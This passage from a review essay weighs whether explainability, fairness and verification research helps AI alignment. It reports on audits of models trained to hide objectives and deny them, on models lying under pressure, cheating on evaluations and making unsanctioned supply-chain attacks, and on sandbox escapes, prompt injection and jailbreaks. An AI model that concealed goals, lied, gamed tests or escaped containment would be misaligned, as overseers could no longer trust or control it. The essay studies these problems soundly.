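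Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether sparse autoencoders improve classification from a model's activations. Their 113 tasks included telling whether a headline had appeared on the front page. For each task, they chose whichever of five ordinary methods did best on a validation set. They then added probes built from sparse autoencoder features to the options and chose again. This time, one of the new probes did best on the validation set for 14 tasks, and average performance on the final test fell slightly.

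The researchers had expected sparse autoencoder features to help more in hard conditions. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and flipped up to half of the labels, but the autoencoders had no average advantage in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance by being in another language, plain logistic regression generalized better. One autoencoder probe meant to detect the phrase "living room" used a feature that responded to equipment for scientific experiments.

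The method that alignment researchers had developed performed worse than the ordinary one on a task they care about. This counts against automatically discounting the relevance of mainstream research to alignment.

*Position* (2025) partly defends sparse autoencoders. In tasks like these, somebody already knows which concept to look for. Sparse autoencoders may be more useful for discovering concepts nobody has thought of, such as an unsuspected bias in a model's outputs. This distinction is reasonable, and a hidden goal is usually one of the unknown concepts.

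### Audits for hidden objectives

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran a blind test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit supposed biases of reward models and to conceal this. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. The three that succeeded could examine its internals and training data, while the fourth could only talk to it. Because the successful teams had several sources of evidence, the test shows that deep access helps but not how much interpretability contributed.

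In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison with an AI agent as the auditor. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country or a habit of inventing citations, and trained the models not to confess. The agent questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its behaviour. Using only ordinary conversation, the agent was right in 35.5% of runs.

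The best addition raised this to 58.0% without examining the model's internals. It used a second language model to write many fragments of text for the target to continue, because continuations sometimes reveal what a model would deny in conversation. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. A technique that pushed a model's activations towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%, largely because the models then reported faults they didn't have.

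Extra tools helped in some cases. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when a specific law came up. In one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs without extra tools and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which had detected features related to governance and criticism of government. But the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs with either of two tools that simply prompted the model in many ways.

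The benefit of looking inside the models depended heavily on how they had been trained. Averaged over five tools, it raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the milder training against confessing. On models with the tougher training, the agent did slightly worse with the same tools. Nobody knows which of these a naturally misaligned model would resemble. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises the same doubt about auditing games in general, since a tool that finds planted behaviours may not find ones that arose by themselves.

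Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents often failed to use good evidence. In one case the hidden behaviour was cheating on programming tests, and a sparse autoencoder found features about the input format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. More capable auditors might make better use of the same tools.

### How heat maps did

Probes and autoencoders are a small part of explainability research. Much of the older work is on feature attribution, the methods that produce heat maps. A planted trojan is a good test of these methods because the right answer is known. If a small patch causes a classifier to mislabel a picture, a good heat map should highlight the patch.

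*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) describes this test on 100 pictures. The baseline was an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using the network. Only one attribution method, occlusion, consistently beat it. Occlusion covers part of the picture and measures how much the network's output changes. Several other methods were slightly better than the edge detector on average, including LIME and Shapley value sampling, two of the best-known techniques in the field.

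Attribution can work better as a statistical signal than as a picture for people to inspect. *MISA* (2021) describes a detector that first checks whether the attributions for a new input look unlike those for clean inputs. If they do, it copies the input's most important features into clean pictures and checks whether the model gives those pictures the same suspicious label. This caught several types of trigger without prior knowledge of the attack. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, includes similar methods but warns that they may not suit tasks like object detection, where triggers usually don't produce such obvious anomalies.

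Even the successful version works only when the input contains the trigger, so it could serve as an alarm on a running system but would be little help in auditing a model before release.

### Erasing a concept

Fairness researchers have also used linear classifiers to find and delete directions in which a network encodes gender. If a classifier can predict a person's gender from the network's activations, its weights give one such direction.

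Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, turned this into a procedure. For a direction $w$ of length 1, the edited activations are

$$x'=x-(w\cdot x)\,w$$

Suppose $w=(0.6,0.8)$ and a network represents two short biographies, one of a man and one of a woman, as $(2,1)$ and $(-0.4,-2.2)$. Their components along $w$ are 2 and −2, so the classifier can tell them apart. Subtracting those components leaves both biographies at $(0.8,-0.6)$, and the classifier can no longer distinguish them. Real activations have hundreds of dimensions and encode gender along many directions, so the researchers trained a new classifier on the edited data, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear classifier could predict gender.

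On a set of word representations, 35 rounds of the method reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 49.3%. In a network that predicted people's professions from their biographies, the method reduced the typical gap between men and women in how often the network identified the right profession from 0.184 to 0.095. Overall accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

The method left a lot behind, though. A small nonlinear network could still predict gender from the edited word representations 85.0% of the time.

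Belrose and colleagues found a more precise way to erase a concept and described it in *LEACE* (2023). They proved that a linear classifier can't learn anything useful about a concept, as measured by the usual training losses, exactly when every group has the same average activations. This makes repeated rounds unnecessary. Their formula first rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, then removes the part that correlates with the concept, and finally undoes the rescaling:

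$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P\,W\,(x-\mathbb{E}[X])$$

Here $W$ is the rescaling, $W^{+}$ reverses it, and $P$ picks out the part to remove. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, that part is at most one direction for a concept with two values. Ravfogel and colleagues had used 300 classifiers on their most complex representations. On a similar profession task, LEACE cut the gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and lowered accuracy by only two points. But when the researchers refitted the profession classifier to the edited data, the gap rose again to 0.158.

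The theorem also implies that linear erasure can leave other differences between groups intact. If one group has activations of −1 and 1 and another has −3 and 3, both average 0, so the data already pass the test. But checking whether a value is more than 2 away from zero separates the groups perfectly, and a deep network can make checks like that.

### Erasure on alignment problems

The most direct application of Ravfogel and colleagues' procedure to deception uses it as a measuring tool. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked language models to argue for right and wrong answers to factual questions and trained probes to tell the arguments apart. They then applied the procedure, largely unchanged, and counted how many directions they had to delete before the probes failed. The count ranged from 20 in a 3-billion-parameter model to nearly 100 in larger ones. This fits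 Natarajan and colleagues' finding that no single probe detects every lie. It also suggests that deleting one or two directions would not remove deception, although arguing for a wrong answer on request is a weak stand-in for deceiving someone.

Some researchers have tried to prevent models from acquiring bad behaviour during training. Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the rate of broad misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6% when researchers deleted a direction associated with a bad persona throughout such training. The model still learned the coding task. Deleting a random direction lowered the rate only to 4.4%.

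Deleting the direction instead of pushing against it seems to matter. In another of the paper's experiments, on a different model, steering the activations away from the persona during training raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%, while deletion lowered it. Deletion only sets a component to zero, but steering can keep pushing it towards values unfamiliar to the model. The steering result comes from a single training run, so it may not replicate.

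*BLOCK-EM* (2026) takes a related approach, penalizing a model during training for strengthening a small set of internal features. This reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95%, but the misalignment returned with longer training, apparently through other features or layers. Belrose and colleagues had raised a similar worry in 2023, that training might get around the erasure of a concept by encoding it nonlinearly.

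It is hard to say how much of this to credit to fairness research. Deleting a persona direction is mathematically the same as one round of Ravfogel and colleagues' procedure, but projection is a standard operation in linear algebra, and the researchers could have got it elsewhere. The work that more clearly descends from fairness research is mostly not about alignment. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) used LEACE to erase information about whether something is political from language models' activations. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) found that LEACE reliably makes a feature harder for a network to learn, while more powerful versions backfired. It also notes that closely related methods can remove a language model's safety training.

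Fairness and alignment are also linked in theory. Counterfactual fairness requires that a decision would have been the same if someone's race or gender had been different. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves that, in problems with a single decision, every optimal policy violates this requirement exactly when the agent has a "response incentive" on the attribute, meaning that the agent can't act optimally without responding to the attribute. A lender may want to rule out a response incentive on race, while the developer of an agent may want to ensure one on a shutdown command. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), an earlier version of the work, shows how to check for these incentives using a diagram of causes and effects. This work applied a theory of agents' incentives to fairness, so it shows that the two subjects share some structure, but not that fairness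 research has helped with alignment.

The evidence that fairness methods transfer to alignment problems is thin. It consists of a few small experiments with one family of tools, and none of the experiments removed a hidden goal from a model that already had one. Cooney and colleagues' models with a secret belief about the user's gender would be a natural place to try, since the tools were built to erase gender information.

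### What a certified bound proves

To verify an image classifier, researchers usually try to prove that the correct label keeps the highest score under every allowed change:

$$f_y(x')-\max_{j\neq y}f_j(x')>0\quad\text{for all } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|\le\epsilon$$

A verifier can't try every $x'$, so it works out a range for each part of the network in turn. For example, a tiny network might have one input $x$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and two internal values, $h_1=2x-0.5$ and $h_2=1-x$. Then $h_1$ must lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and $h_2$ between 0.4 and 0.6. If the margin of the correct label is $h_1+h_2-0.5$, it can't fall below $0.3+0.4-0.5=0.2$. Because this certified bound is positive, no input in the range can change the label.

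But the bound is loose. The margin equals $x$, so it never falls below 0.4. The verifier treated $h_1$ and $h_2$ as if both could be at their lowest together, but one rises as the other falls. If the last term had been −0.8, the true minimum would have been 0.1 and the certified one −0.1, so the verifier couldn't have confirmed a label that was in fact safe. This slack builds up from layer to layer, which is one reason large networks are hard to verify.

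Better verifiers, such as α,β-CROWN, track how the values move together and can handle image networks with millions of parameters. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) went further with randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to a picture many times and takes a vote among the resulting labels. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning label comes up with probability at least $p>0.5$, no change to the picture smaller than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.84$, that limit is about 0.5.

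They certified 49% accuracy at this radius on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using a network with about 25 million parameters. The guarantee holds with high probability and applies to the vote, not to the original network. It also covers only small changes. A change of size 0.5, spread evenly over a typical ImageNet picture, moves each colour value by about a third of a step on the 0-to-255 scale. The network is also small compared with the language model Gopher, which has more than 10,000 times as many parameters.

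Researchers have applied some of this to language models. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2023) addresses attacks that append a string of nonsense to a harmful request to get it past a filter. The method deletes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time and runs the filter on every shortened version. If the attacker added no more tokens than the method deletes, one version must be the original request, so the method catches the attack whenever the filter would have caught the plain request. This is a sound guarantee against a real problem, but that problem is misuse, and the guarantee depends on a filter trained in the ordinary way.

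### Proofs about what a model has learned

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tried to prove claims about a model's overall behaviour. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read a short list of numbers and output the largest. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, they could prove a model's accuracy by running it on all $64^4$ lists, or about 16.8 million, but this method would be infeasible for a model with realistic inputs.

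A shorter proof has to use some understanding of how the model works. If researchers can show that the model attends most to the largest number and then copies it, they can bound the errors at each step without running the model on every list. The team produced 102 proof strategies and tried them on 151 models. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and more accurate understanding gave tighter bounds for proofs of a given length.

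Using an explanation of a network to write a short proof about it is a much stricter test of interpretability than whether the explanation sounds right. A trained network never follows its algorithm exactly, and the small leftover errors have no pattern that a short proof could use, so the proof has to allow for the largest possible effect of each one. These worst cases add up quickly even in a tiny model. The experiment, which brought verification and alignment research together on a toy task, showed that these errors make it difficult to extend the method to larger models.

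### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes a far more ambitious use of verification. The approach combines a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

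Suppose an AI system controls the valves in a chemical plant. The world model would be equations for pressure and flow, and the specification might be that the pressure never exceeds 10 bar. The verifier would have to prove that none of the controller's actions can break that limit, even if the controller is a neural network that nobody understands. This is attractive for alignment because the controller would be unable to burst a pipe even if it had a bad goal, so nobody would need to find out what its goal is.

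Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) sets out the main objections to formal verification. Proofs are about symbols, so they apply to the physical world only as far as the world model is right. If the equations for a plant assume that its pipes are sound but one has corroded, that pipe can burst even though the proof is valid. Engineers can often measure the relevant quantities and add a safety margin. But for an AI system that talks to millions of people, the world model would have to predict what they will do with the system's answers, and no existing theory is close to good enough for that.

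Supporters can reply that a world model may include its own uncertainty, and that a proof of a low probability of harm would still be better than the assurances developers offer today. That is plausible for power grids or factory equipment, but much less so for the open-ended assistants that cause most of the worry about hidden goals. The proposal is still a research programme, with no demonstration on a capable general-purpose system that could count as evidence of transfer.

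### When proofs become cheap

Verification has traditionally taken a lot of human labour. Proving seL4, a small operating-system kernel, correct took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. AI systems now write machine-checked proofs in large numbers, including proofs of research-level mathematics, so the human labour needed is falling sharply. People also don't have to trust the AI system that wrote a proof, because a small, separate program checks every step.

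A verified program can still fail to do what people want if its specification is incomplete. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Programmers know about this gap, but a specification for an AI system's behaviour could have many that nobody has noticed. If an AI system also drafts the specification, people still have to check it for gaps, and a misaligned system could leave one on purpose.

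Making proofs easier to produce should help most where the specification is short and already fairly well understood, as it is for the software that confines AI agents. Hollinsworth and colleagues list escapes from sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers run agents, among the recent incidents that worry them. A proof that an agent can't reach the network except through one approved channel would be valuable whatever the agent's goals were. Containing a misaligned system this way would be a large benefit, even though it wouldn't make the system any better aligned.

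Faster provers should help less with the networks themselves. If every true account of what a model does is as long as its list of parameters, a faster prover won't find a shorter one. Progress there depends on the kind of understanding that Gross and colleagues needed, or on training networks that are easier to prove things about. Someone choosing what to work on should therefore expect skill at writing proofs to become less valuable relative to skill at writing specifications.

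### Comparing the three fields

Explainability research has the best evidence that its methods transfer to alignment problems, although nearly all of that evidence concerns probes. Several teams tested probes on models trained to lie, reported both failures and successes, and improved the results within months. Fairness research has contributed a useful operation, but its best results on misalignment may owe little to that field. Verification research has produced a proposal, a careful study of toy models, and strong guarantees about small changes to images.

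These results also help explain why Critch valued explainability research much more highly than Dan, the commenter who worked in hospitals. Dan's low estimate could easily be right if most of the papers are about attribution, while Critch's high score would be reasonable for the work on probes. The average discount for the field then depends mostly on its mix of the two kinds of paper, which a headcount of explainability researchers doesn't measure.

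## Whether the research advances with capabilities anyway

A safety method can work and still make little lasting difference. Suppose it raises a model's score on some safety test from 60 to 70, but next year's larger model scores 70 with or without it. The method brought the improvement forward by a year and added nothing after that. If a property improves whenever models become more capable, one more researcher working on it adds little. Critics can raise this objection against both mainstream research and research labelled as alignment. Critch made a related point about robustness, which companies already have commercial reasons to pay for.

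On this view, research should aim for differential progress, which is improvement in safety beyond what general gains in ability would have brought.

If the objection is right about some problem, people who work on capabilities are solving that problem unintentionally, so they should be included in the total used to estimate neglectedness, as Leech's formula allowed.

### From a rule of thumb to a measurement

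In the 2022 post about *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks and a co-author asked how much general progress would help with each research problem, and how much progress on that problem would help general capabilities. They wanted it to help capabilities very little, because research that also makes models more powerful can add to the danger. This is why they preferred work on honesty to work on truthfulness. An honest model says only what it believes, while a truthful one also has to be right, so work on truthfulness includes work on ordinary accuracy.

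Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to replace such judgements with a measurement. Hendrycks was one of them. They proposed defining AI safety research as a set of goals that are "empirically separable" from general advances in capabilities, and their title is their word for passing off those advances as progress on safety. The method has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models on many capability benchmarks in a matrix $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Rescale every column to have mean 0 and variance 1. For chat models, the team used 26 models and 12 benchmarks, which covered knowledge, mathematics and common sense.
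2. Find the first principal component of $B$, which is the weighting of the benchmarks along which the models differ most. Each model's weighted total, $(B\cdot PC_1)_i$, is its capabilities score. This one number captured 70.8% of the variance among the chat models.
3. Rank the models by capabilities score and by their score on a safety benchmark, arranged so that higher is safer. Then compute Spearman's rank correlation, which without ties is

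$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. The result is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues write it as a percentage, and the correlations below are percentages too.

Here is an invented example with five models and two capability benchmarks:

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Resisting jailbreaks | Avoiding flattery |
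|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −2.0 | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| B | 50 | 30 | −0.5 | 45 | 60 | 85 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 1.0 | 60 | 20 | 50 |
| D | 70 | 20 | 0.0 | 65 | 40 | 60 |
| E | 80 | 40 | 1.5 | 80 | 70 | 40 |

With two positively correlated benchmarks, the first principal component weights both equally, at about 0.71. Model A is 1.41 standard deviations below average on each, so its capabilities score is $0.71\times(-1.41)\times2\approx-2$. The component captures 75% of the variance in this example.

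From least to most capable, the models are A, B, D, C, E. From least to most truthful, they are A, B, C, D, E, so only C and D are out of place, by one rank each. The squared differences add up to 2, so $\rho=1-12/120=90\%$. The same calculation gives 10% for resisting jailbreaks and −90% for avoiding flattery. If these were real data, we would expect the next model, if more capable, to be more truthful and to flatter its users more, but we would have little idea how well it would resist jailbreaks.

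### The results in 2024

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A safety benchmark that correlates about that strongly with capabilities is hard to distinguish from another capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low.

| Area | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|
| Preference alignment | MT-Bench 78.7%, Chatbot Arena 62.1% |
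| Scalable oversight | QuALITY 88.8%, GPQA 77.7% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA 81.2% |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS 82.2% |
| Static adversarial robustness | ANLI 81.5%, AdvGLUE 65.5%, ImageNet-A (pictures) 97.9% |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval 33.2%, CrowS-Pairs 28.5%, BBQ's ambiguous questions −37.3% |
| Calibration | 20.1% for text, 15.2% for pictures |
| Dynamic adversarial robustness | Three kinds of jailbreak −28.4% to −42.8%, pixel attacks on pictures −41.8% |
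| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | −66.8% |
| Weaponization risk | −81.1% to −87.5% |

Static robustness tests reuse a fixed set of hard inputs, many built to fool older models. Dynamic tests mostly use a program that searches for attacks. The weaponization figures come from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity on which models that know less do better.

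Three kinds of mainstream research (bias, calibration and resistance to optimized attacks) pass the test on at least some benchmarks. Preference alignment and scalable oversight, which are about as central to research labelled as alignment as anything on the list, fail it. Someone who discounts research because it lacks that label would have predicted roughly the opposite. The result doesn't look self-serving, since Hendrycks helped create both ETHICS and ImageNet-A.

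Adversarial training of the kind in the Liu paper does fairly well by this measure. The pixel attacks on pictures used the same limit as that paper, 8 steps out of 255, and more accurate networks were, if anything, worse at resisting them. But about four-fifths of the 63 networks in this comparison were versions of four architectures, trained against attacks of different sizes. Training against larger attacks usually somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures. The −41.8% may therefore mostly reflect that trade-off, and it is weak evidence about what happens as vision models improve.

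The table doesn't cover explainability. Ren and colleagues left out transparency and trojans because those areas had no well-established benchmarks, and they reported nothing on formal verification. Their results therefore don't show whether explainability research, including the work on probes, or formal verification advances with capabilities.

### How the choice of metric changes the verdict

Calibration passes only on one of the two measures that Ren and colleagues tried. The other, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy for text and 98.5% for pictures. They explain the gap by splitting the Brier score into two parts. For a system that always states the same confidence $c$ and is right a fraction $a$ of the time, the split is

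$$(a-c)^2+a(1-a)$$

The first part is the calibration error, and the second depends only on accuracy. A system that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores $0+0.09$, while one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores $0+0.24$. Lower scores are better, so the second system looks nearly three times worse even though both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score is therefore safe for comparing two calibration methods on one model, but using it to compare two models mostly compares their accuracy.

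TruthfulQA has a similar problem. The 81.2% correlation is for its multiple-choice version. When the chat models wrote their own answers and a judge scored only whether those were true, the correlation dropped to 32.8%, probably in part because a model can avoid falsehoods by declining to comment. It rose to 72.9% when answers also had to be informative to count.

### What a correlation leaves open

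The method measures benchmarks, and a benchmark can poorly represent the field that uses it. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. Researchers in scalable oversight use it to compare how much different supervision methods help when the model is held fixed. A bigger model's higher unaided score does not show this. MT-Bench consists of 80 conversations graded for helpfulness, so it covers very little of what alignment researchers worry about.

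Ren and colleagues reasonably answer that people ignore instructions about how to use a benchmark. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes a set of unambiguous questions that its creators meant only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Scores on that set have a 76.8% correlation with capabilities, and Google DeepMind reported them as a safety result anyway. This is a good argument for designing better benchmarks, but it does little to show that scalable oversight is capabilities research.

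A low correlation with capabilities doesn't show that a benchmark is relevant to alignment, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. How often a model uses semicolons, for example, probably has little to do with its capabilities. Noise also lowers correlations, so a noisy enough safety benchmark will pass any test that only requires a low correlation. If the true correlation is 80%, but only a quarter of the variation in a benchmark's scores reflects real differences between models, the measured correlation falls to about $80\%\times\sqrt{0.25}=40\%$.

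To check a benchmark's relevance, researchers need to know whether it predicts the failure they care about. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) tested whether nine standard measures predicted harmful behaviour that models learned through reinforcement learning in three environments. Few were consistently related to that behaviour. Sycophancy scores were among the best predictors, but the researchers considered the link robust in only one environment.

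A high correlation is also easy to over-interpret, because all 26 chat models had already been trained to be helpful, and much of that training came out of alignment research. If every developer adopts a safety method that works better on larger models, benchmark scores will correlate closely with capabilities, even though the safety property would disappear without the method. Ren and colleagues partly accept this, since they suggest judging new techniques by whether they make safety improve with scale. In their favour, the correlation for MT-Bench was still 64.2% among base models, which have had no chat training.

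Ranks also don't show how large the improvement is. If five models score 30.0, 30.1, 30.2, 30.3 and 30.4 in order of capability, the correlation is 100%, but gains this small give no reason to expect scale to solve the problem soon.

A safety score can correlate negatively with capabilities because weak models are too incompetent to be dangerous. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that people may reasonably judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because it can produce weapon designs that GPT-2 can't. Similarly, safety scores on WMDP fall as models gain general knowledge. Suppressing hazardous knowledge is therefore a real problem for targeted work, but the falling scores are little evidence about whether more capable models have worse goals.

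### Failures that the benchmarks miss

Alignment researchers can reply that scores on preference benchmarks improve with scale because the benchmarks cover only situations where failures are easy to see. An agent with a misgeneralized goal does well in every test that resembles its training. Ren and colleagues concede that if such edge cases persist in more capable models, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them.

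*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which comes from much of the same team, supports the reply by measuring honesty separately from accuracy. The researchers asked a model neutral questions to find out what it believed about a fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, then gave it a task that pressured it to say something else. They counted a statement that contradicted the belief as a lie. Across 27 models, the correlation with training compute was 87.3% for accuracy and −59.9% for honesty. A developer who looked only at TruthfulQA would have thought that honesty was improving without any work directed at it.

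Incompetence may again explain some of the −59.9%. A model without a consistent belief can't contradict it, and the scoring counts such cases as honest, which probably raises the weaker models' honesty scores. But the best-known models of the time still lied in 26.6% to 63.0% of cases, so capability hadn't eliminated lying.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that steering Llama 3.3 70B's internal activations towards honesty raised its MASK score from 53.6% to 81.2%. The underlying model was the same before and after, so scale can't explain the gain. This is a clear example of differential progress, at least on this benchmark.

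More recent evaluations of agents support the same conclusion. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on.) Two months earlier, the institute had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities. These are a few observations rather than a correlation across many models, but MT-Bench would not detect this kind of behavior.

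Ren and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that verbal arguments are a poor guide to what will improve with scale. The forecasts in the 2022 post bear on this claim because they relied on verbal arguments and did fairly well. Hendrycks and his co-author saw little evidence that honesty would improve by default, which fits the MASK results. They thought that scale would probably make power-seeking worse, which fits results from a set of text adventure games where avoiding power had a correlation of −46.1% with capabilities. They also doubted that scale would solve robustness, and they were right about jailbreaks but wrong about the static tests.

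### Has the ranking held?

The models behind the 2024 results are now old, and correlations of this kind can change sign. In the early 2020s, larger models did worse on TruthfulQA because they had learned more popular misconceptions, but by 2024 larger models did better.

The closest thing to a large re-test is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), who ran 53 models, including some from late 2025 and 2026, on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the analysis. The benchmarks at the extremes of the old ranking have mostly stayed there. Scores on ethics tests still correlate with capabilities, and the group of "unsafe behaviour" benchmarks, which includes WMDP and sycophancy, still has a strong negative correlation with capabilities. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests measure something more distinct from capabilities. The main results were similar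 for models released before and after October 2024.

The result for bias has changed, mostly because of which questions the researchers scored. Desai and colleagues averaged accuracy on BBQ's ambiguous and unambiguous questions, and found that the resulting score behaves more like a reasoning test than like other tests of bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks John may be biased or may just reason badly. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless reported BBQ accuracy in their recent releases of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and neither reported any other bias benchmark in the study's collection.

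They didn't include MT-Bench, GPQA or a measure of calibration, so their study can't show whether preference alignment, scalable oversight and calibration have kept their places. They also found that they could better predict how similarly two benchmarks ranked models from whether the benchmarks used a language model as the judge than from whether they claimed to measure the same thing. Some of the differences between areas in the old figures may therefore come from test format, which is another reason to be careful with those figures.

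It has become harder to tell whether robustness improves with capabilities, because the important attacks now target agents that read web pages and use tools. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) covers a public competition in which attackers hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read. The attacks succeeded slightly less often against more capable models, but the correlation of −31% could easily be due to chance. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers an earlier competition, found little or no consistent relationship. *AgentPerturb* (2026) reports a weak positive trend across ten recent models, also not statistically significant. Two DeepSeek models that differed by one point in capability differed more than tenfold in how much performance they lost under disturbance.

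The strongest evidence that scale helps is in *CAVEAT* (2026), which tests shopping agents on sites that try to steer them towards worse purchases. At low reasoning effort, no version of GPT-5 ever made the best purchase, while GPT-5.5 made it 11.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51.7%. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 90.0%. Extra reasoning had also helped an older model, o1-preview, against human attackers in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). If this pattern holds for other attacks, dynamic robustness will become more like the areas that advance with capabilities anyway. However, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists several benchmarks on which more capable agents were more vulnerable or misbehaved more.

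Some of this disagreement is probably noise. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation was −44% across 21 models and −16% after they expanded the set to 40. The correlation between capability and resisting jailbreaks went from 8% to 34%. Neither change was statistically clear. They also found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −64% across seven models, but it disappeared when they tested 18.

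The 2024 study had 26 chat models, which is better but still not many, and eight of them belonged to a single family, Qwen 1.5. In a sample that size, a measured correlation of 30% is compatible with a true one from about −10% to 60%. Areas near the 40% line between low and high correlations could therefore belong on either side, and their order shouldn't carry much weight. The figures for sycophancy and hazardous knowledge at one end, and for static question sets at the other, are too far from the line for this to matter.

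Wang, Han and colleagues also found that models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on which company made them. The organisers of the 2026 competition concluded that robustness depended more on a model's family and training recipe than on capability. Developers' choices evidently still affect these properties, so targeted research has room to improve them.

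## Where established alignment methods came from

Leech also checked the 2020 estimate against history. If mainstream research contributes about as much to alignment as labelled research does, it should have some recognisable successes. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Leech listed some that came to mind:

- AIXI (2000) is a theoretically optimal agent that no computer could run, and Gödel machines (2003) are programs that would rewrite themselves after proving that the change was an improvement.
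- Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from someone's behaviour, and imitation learning copies the behaviour directly.
- TAMER (2009) lets a person train an agent by giving it feedback. In active reward learning (2014), the agent also chooses what to ask about.
- Adversarial training (2015), a measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings (2005), and Michael Wooldridge's work on game theory complete the list.

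Comprehensive AI Services and mesa-optimisers were the two labelled results from 2019 that seemed more significant to Leech. The first is a proposal that advanced AI might arrive as many specialised services instead of a single agent. A mesa-optimiser is a trained system that pursues its own goal, which may differ from its training objective. Shlegeris used this comparison against Leech's estimate.

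The comparison is difficult, though, because both results from 2019 are mainly ways of describing a problem, while most of Leech's list consists of methods and formal models. The researchers who trained the CoinRun agent needed both an account of how a system can learn the wrong goal and a reinforcement learning algorithm, and it isn't obvious which contributed more.

The list is also incomplete, as Leech acknowledged. It includes two relatives of the best-known alignment method but leaves out the closest one.

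### Learning rewards from human preferences

That method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which developers train a system against a reward model learned from people's judgements.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, had a version of this for robots. They were thinking of swarms, where an engineer may know what the swarm should do but not what reward to give each robot, and can't demonstrate the behaviour either. The engineer can still say which of two attempts looked better. So the robot shows a new behaviour, the engineer ranks it against the best one so far, and the robot updates its estimate of what the engineer wants. That estimate was a simple weighted sum,

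$$J(u)=w\cdot u$$

where $u$ lists the share of time the robot spent in each kind of situation. With weights of 1 for moving freely and −2 for touching a wall, a robot that spent 70% of its time moving and 30% touching a wall would score 0.1. One that split its time equally would score −0.5.

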